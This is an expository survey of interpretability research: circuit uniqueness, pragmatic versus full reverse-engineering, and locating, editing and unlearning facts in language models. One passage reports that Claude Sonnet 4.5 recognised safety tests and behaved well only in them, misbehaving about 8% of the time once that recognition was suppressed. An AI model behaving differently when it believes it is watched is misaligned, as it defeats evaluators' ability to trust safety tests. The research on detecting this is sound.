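Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for competing circuits in pretrained language models. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons had reported that removing a group of 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz ran a similar experiment on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, asking who killed the father of the film's main character. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba".

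Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them on this question and others like it. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question. The full group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it too.

Such subsets may not be separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, so two separate groups of five can each change the answer. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Yavuz found much the same pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the other 13. (Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results.)

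### Different circuits for rare and common words

Circuits can also differ in ways that seem to reflect the input. Bayat Makou and colleagues used prompts with the pattern "A B C D … A B C", which the model should continue with "D". They sorted words into four groups by frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed all four. They then used the pruning algorithm ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in all.

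The circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more connections. In every model, circuits from the same frequency group overlapped more than circuits from different groups, but the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) averaged 0.385 within a group and 0.366 between groups.

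To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others, so connections found only for rare words were almost as useful for common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

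ACDC found different circuits even when the samples of words came from the same frequency group. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a group, yet each circuit worked about as well on the samples used to find the other two as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the model has several routes for the same computation, and that small differences between samples determine which ones ACDC prunes.

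### Keeping components or keeping connections

Circuits are usually scored with source-level evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing connections of each component and would have hidden this result. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the algorithm selected. Suppose a head has 50 outgoing connections and two circuits each keep a different one. At source level, both circuits are scored with all 50, so this difference disappears.

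The 85-point rise in apparent accuracy mentioned earlier came from the largest model, where the connections common to all five conditions were about 12% accurate at edge level and 97% at source level. In the smallest model, the rise was 22 points.

### A control with two real mechanisms

Finding no difference in function is convincing only if the test would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads disrupted the copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse.

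The researchers then put these six models through the same procedure as the Pythia models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. More importantly, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This makes the result on word frequency much more credible. But the test could still miss subtler differences in mechanism, because a split between attention heads and MLPs is about as clear as such a difference can be. It also ignores differences between token positions or between features within a component. A smaller study of verb agreement gave similar results, in which connections from one frequency group were 94% to 99% as useful on the others.

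### Circuits that are not interchangeable

In other cases, different circuits do reflect different mechanisms. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small relies on different signals depending on the order of the names in a sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found for variants of one task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. It proposes grouping examples by likely mechanism, then looking for a separate circuit in each group.

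The researcher's choice of method can matter more than the choice of examples. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) obtained circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small from 7,561 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about how large it was and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits disagreed 38% of the time on the same comparison, so the circuits the method found agreed more often than chance, but not often enough for two analysts to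 rely on reaching the same conclusion.

Unlike the circuits for rare and common words, these circuits were not interchangeable. Two of them got the same examples right hardly more often than expected by chance, given their overall accuracy. However, many of the circuits were poor. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest were right only about half the time. The copying circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. The two studies are therefore compatible, because good circuits found by one method may be interchangeable while circuits of a different size or from a different method may not be.

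The answer also depends on whether researchers build circuits from large or small units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components vary little across both inputs and tasks, because they contain largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons differ between tasks, but also between inputs for the same task. A circuit built from large units can therefore look unique while revealing little about the task.

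### Ways to choose between explanations

Many explanations are about equally simple, so preferring the simplest one may not settle which is correct. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Simplicity also depends on what we count. Using only "and", "or" and "not", the first formula for XOR takes four operations and the second takes five. If "and not" counts as one operation, both take three.

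Stricter causal tests help more when either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but scores poorly on completeness, so only the circuit with both heads passes both tests.

Méloux and colleagues suggest enforcing all the requirements of causal abstraction. An explanation would then have to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Parameter decomposition similarly requires that researchers be able to remove unneeded parts in any combination.

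A stricter test can also rule out an explanation that passes the ordinary ones. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the right answer's lead by 27%, zeroing random neurons did almost nothing, and the effect held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital. Causal tests are still limited, because if the alignment map can take any form, every algorithm that solves the task will fit the network under some map.

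Another proposal is to combine several kinds of evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their circuits' connections, the circuits' performance on each other's inputs, and the model's activations. When they swapped activations between frequency groups, the four larger models gave the predicted output at least 94% of the time. They recommend extracting at least three circuits and keeping the connections that most of them share. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses formal guarantees to address the same instability, in which replacing examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit. This approach looks for what interchangeable circuits have in common instead of one true circuit, and the common part may be all that the evidence can identify.

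We could also accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. The comparison applies to a neural network only if rival explanations of it also make identical predictions. Physicists can prove that their two formulations agree, but researchers have usually compared circuits on one narrow set of inputs, and circuits that agree on those inputs may not agree on others. For example, many of Drori's pruned circuits for choosing pronouns failed on sentences unlike those used to find them.

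### Asking only that an explanation be useful

A looser standard requires only that an explanation help people predict or control a network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and chooses a "proxy task" to measure progress towards it on today's models. The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. Under "method minimalism", researchers try simple techniques first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

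The team gives two main reasons for the change. Models now do more things worth explaining, such as recognising when someone is testing them, and attempts at full understanding have made less progress than the team hoped. SAEs still leave significant errors, and backup components make causal experiments hard to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but says it learned far more by trying them on tasks than by measuring how well they reconstructed activations. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on new kinds of data, which turned out to be mostly false. It still values SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, and it considers full reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

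Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and so never misbehaved in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition, then subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers did not need a full account of the mechanism to get this result.

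But the result has two possible explanations. The model may have misbehaved less because it recognised the tests, or changing the activations along that direction may have caused the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind raises the second possibility but thinks it unlikely. If it were true, we could learn little about the unaltered model from the 8% figure. So even a pragmatic researcher sometimes has to find out which of two explanations is right.

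Critics worry about the research that a pragmatic approach would discourage. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the benefits of their work. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team concedes that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but expects that too many researchers already favour it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that requiring methods to beat simple baselines on a task will select those that improve the score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

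Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defends the goal of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that researchers have made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing. One commenter replies that models absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could hold it all in mind.

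Gao's best example would satisfy both sides. From their circuit for closing brackets, his team correctly predicted that the full model would make a mistake on long nested lists. The same experiment would have ruled out a rival circuit that implied no such mistake.

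## Does knowing where something is represented show where to change it?

Researchers often test a mapping by editing the network. If a model stores the location of the Space Needle in one layer, editing that layer should change the model's answers about the Space Needle and little else. The same edit should work less well in other layers, but few early studies checked this.

### Knowledge neurons

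Some of the first evidence came from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and used integrated gradients to score every MLP neuron by its estimated effect on the probability of "Dublin". They repeated this with differently worded prompts and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This was meant to exclude neurons that responded to the wording rather than the fact.

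"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. This average depends partly on the cut-off, which the researchers adjusted until the average fell between two and five. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. A 29% fall would only take a probability of 0.80 down to 0.57, so the knowledge neurons matter but don't hold the whole fact.

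### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made a more specific claim about GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They located facts with a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researcher saves all the activations.
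2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The score for that place in the network is

effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Needle" or part of it), recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention heads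 later copy those facts to the end of the prompt.

They tested this with an edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that receives a key k (the layer's neuron activations) and returns a value Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. It runs the model on short random texts followed by "The Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last token. This average is the key, k*.
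2. It uses gradient descent to find an MLP output, v*, that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. It changes the matrix so that k* now returns v*:

W(new) = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

C records which neuron activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other memories. If we ignore C and let k* be (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value exactly, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. Editing a fact about the Space Needle can therefore affect subjects with similar keys.

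On a standard test with 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so 99.6% of the time, so producing the new answer is weak evidence about where the old one was stored. Meng and colleagues relied more on a harder test with false statements. In that test, ROME's edits also worked when the prompt was reworded and didn't change answers about other subjects, while other methods achieved only one of the two.

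The second step searches for any vector that will make the model predict "Paris", so the new information comes from the search. A successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that "Seattle" was stored there. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

### Tracing hardly predicts where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. ROME and its successor, MEMIT, edit this model within layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

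The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to rewrite at the layers where its tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained:

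| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little to explain apart from the last layer's failures. But the result held for other measures of success, a second model, a second dataset, and a different way of locating facts.

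Hase and colleagues also considered whether replacing a fact was simply the wrong test. They tried five kinds of edit, illustrated here with the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

| Edit | Goal |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
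| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject |

These edits used ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, which left room for tracing to explain more, but the tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points. They helped most with fact forcing, which closely resembles tracing and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Tracing's failure to help with erasure is more surprising, because removing a fact would seem to require knowing where it is.

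### Why the right location can be the wrong place to edit

One possibility is that tracing finds the wrong location. Tracing is a denoising test, so it cannot show that a layer is necessary. Hase and colleagues also restored five neighbouring layers at a time, which makes the location less precise. But they got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero, so the problem is not specific to denoising.

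An edit might also override a stored fact without changing how it is stored. Suppose an MLP in layer 17 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit in layer 6 adds 10 to the logit of "Paris". With the other contributions equal, the model answers "Paris", although layer 17 still contributes as much to "Seattle" as before. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some of them do. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers around can badly damage it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues cite a study in which changing the order of layers made little difference, so whether it matters remains unsettled.

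Hase and colleagues favor the explanation that tracing and editing are used for different purposes. Researchers use tracing to find where a fact is carried when the model runs normally, and editing to find where a change has the desired effect. A plumber can stop a leak at the main valve without finding the broken pipe. On this view, the tracing results can be correct without helping researchers choose a layer to edit, and a successful edit does not confirm them.

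This evidence covers short English prompts, whole layers and models with at most 6 billion parameters. It does not rule out a closer connection for smaller components, such as the parts of weights that Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand to change how a model completed emoticons.

### Edits that work at random locations

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested smaller components (attention heads) on a broader behaviour (truthfulness). An earlier study had used probes to find 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to represent truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector to each of these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random heads, and it worked much less well, as expected if truthfulness is located in the heads the probes found.

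They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimized for each set of heads on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. With these edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training the outputs of all the attention layers. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched that result alone, and none of those five had scored well with the probes.

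The edits were not entirely local, however. Each one had the form

new output = Wo + (a · o) Wb

where o is the combined output of all the heads in a layer and W is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. Wang and Veitch confined b, the vector added, to the chosen heads. The strength of the edit, a · o, could still depend on every head in the layer, so an edit to a random head could use information from the others. This makes its success less mysterious, but it doesn't rescue the original inference, because edits to the 16 chosen heads had the same advantage.

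The formula also shows that a simple change to the weights can do the same thing as steering (adding a vector to the activations while the model runs). ROME's edit has this form too, since it adds a multiple of Λ that depends on how closely the current activations match the key. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, November 2026) applies this reasoning to a widely shared example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by writing a program that changed some of its MLP weights. Before the edit, the small model often got stuck in loops. ZhiW shows that the edit pushes the activations along a fixed direction, built from short texts with and without repetition, by an amount that depends on the current activations. Someone could design this edit without knowing how the weights do mathematics.

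Steering can also mislead researchers about what a direction represents. If a direction stands for one concept, adding more of it should strengthen that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that success at one strength doesn't establish what a vector represents, though Hewitt designed the vectors to behave this way and ordinary steering vectors may not.

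Steering with single neurons, which needs no trained vector, raises the same problem. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write to the residual stream, then steered open models with those neurons' output vectors. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. Trained classifiers were usually better at detecting harmful text, though, so the best tool for changing a behaviour may not be the best for detecting it.

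### Removing knowledge

Overriding a fact may be enough to correct an error, but not to remove dangerous or private information, which has to be gone from every place the model could recover it from. Trying to remove it, known as unlearning, is therefore a harder test of a mapping than replacing one answer with another.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PISCES, a method that uses a second model to break MLP weights into interpretable features, finds those associated with a concept, and removes them from the weights. The paper reports modest gains on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) point out that adversarial prompts or a little retraining can often recover erased knowledge. They hypothesize that this is partly because existing methods ignore the embedding layer, and they propose an addition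 that edits it too. If they are right, the earlier methods correctly located some of the knowledge but missed the part in the embedding layer.

Other recent studies suggest that many unlearning methods leave the knowledge in place. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in publicly released models before and after unlearning, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting but still reveal the information when researchers change the questions. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that an edit was made where the knowledge was stored.

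It would be hard to find every location where a fact is stored, even with a good method. Shone and Dunlap found that models can recall a fact through several paths, and Kadir and colleagues cite studies in which several neurons carry the same fact. They also cite evidence that models answering questions in several steps often bypass the knowledge neurons.

### What an edit shows about a mapping

A successful edit shows that a component can influence a behaviour. It is much better evidence that the component normally produces the behaviour if equally well-optimised edits to other components fail. The evidence is also better if the researcher does not search for a vector that gives the desired answer. The swap of Texas for California is stronger evidence in this respect because Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from another prompt, whereas ROME searches for a vector that makes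 the model answer "Paris".

A failed edit is often even less informative. Wang and Veitch's random heads seemed useless until the researchers found better edits for them. In May 2026, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread described ten groups of three to five features with similar labels. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when edited. For example, three features all seemed related to blue, but only one of them, when suppressed, changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of a sapphire. Someone who had tried only one of the other two could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use a feature for blue. The researchers selected groups with this property, so we can't tell how common it is. A failed edit counts against a mapping mainly when the same kind of edit works on a comparable component and the researcher has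 ruled out backups.

### Choosing the location during training

Researchers can avoid the search by deciding where a model will store something before it learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. The network processes every example normally, but when training works backwards to adjust the weights, a mask reduces or blocks the signal along some connections:

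signal at v = sum over u of α(v→u) · (signal at u) · (effect of v on u)

Here u stands for the units that v feeds into. When every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 for an example stops the network from learning from that example through that connection.

The researchers first trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild them. They let digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. To check the separation, they trained a new decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Training a network on only half of the digits normally gives weaker separation, because the code it learns can represent the others fairly well too.

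In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues sent the learning signal for the word "California" through a single coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Adding a number to that coordinate then steered the model towards writing about California. The coordinate also became associated with words they had not routed this way, such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", an effect they call absorption. Absorption helps when nobody can label every relevant text, but it also makes removal less precise, since someone removing California might not want to remove Oregon.

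They used absorption to remove knowledge from a small model trained on children's stories. The aim was a model that did badly on stories about forests and trees but well on the rest:

1. **Expand:** add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route:** train the model from scratch, making selected words in the forest stories train mainly the extra neurons.
3. **Ablate:** delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other stories to repair any damage.

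When only some of the forest stories had labels, routing worked better than the usual gold standard of leaving unwanted stories out of training, because a filter misses the unlabelled ones and the whole model learns from them. Routing also worked on a model with 700 million parameters.

Later work builds on the same idea. Anthropic's *Selective Gradient Masking* describes a version in which dangerous material updates only the parameters set aside for removal. Restoring the deleted abilities took seven times as much retraining as after conventional unlearning. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced a method for putting knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses into modules that developers can switch on or off. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* instead places chosen concepts at known positions in a model's activations, though only in toy models so far. It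 argues for this approach because a search for all the features of a concept may miss some.

All of these methods require control over training, so they can't locate anything in an existing model. Choosing a location also doesn't guarantee that the knowledge stays there, so Cloud and colleagues tested their digit network with a new decoder. But models trained this way could be used to check localisation methods against a known answer, which is usually unavailable. For example, researchers could test whether causal tracing finds the right coordinate in the California model.
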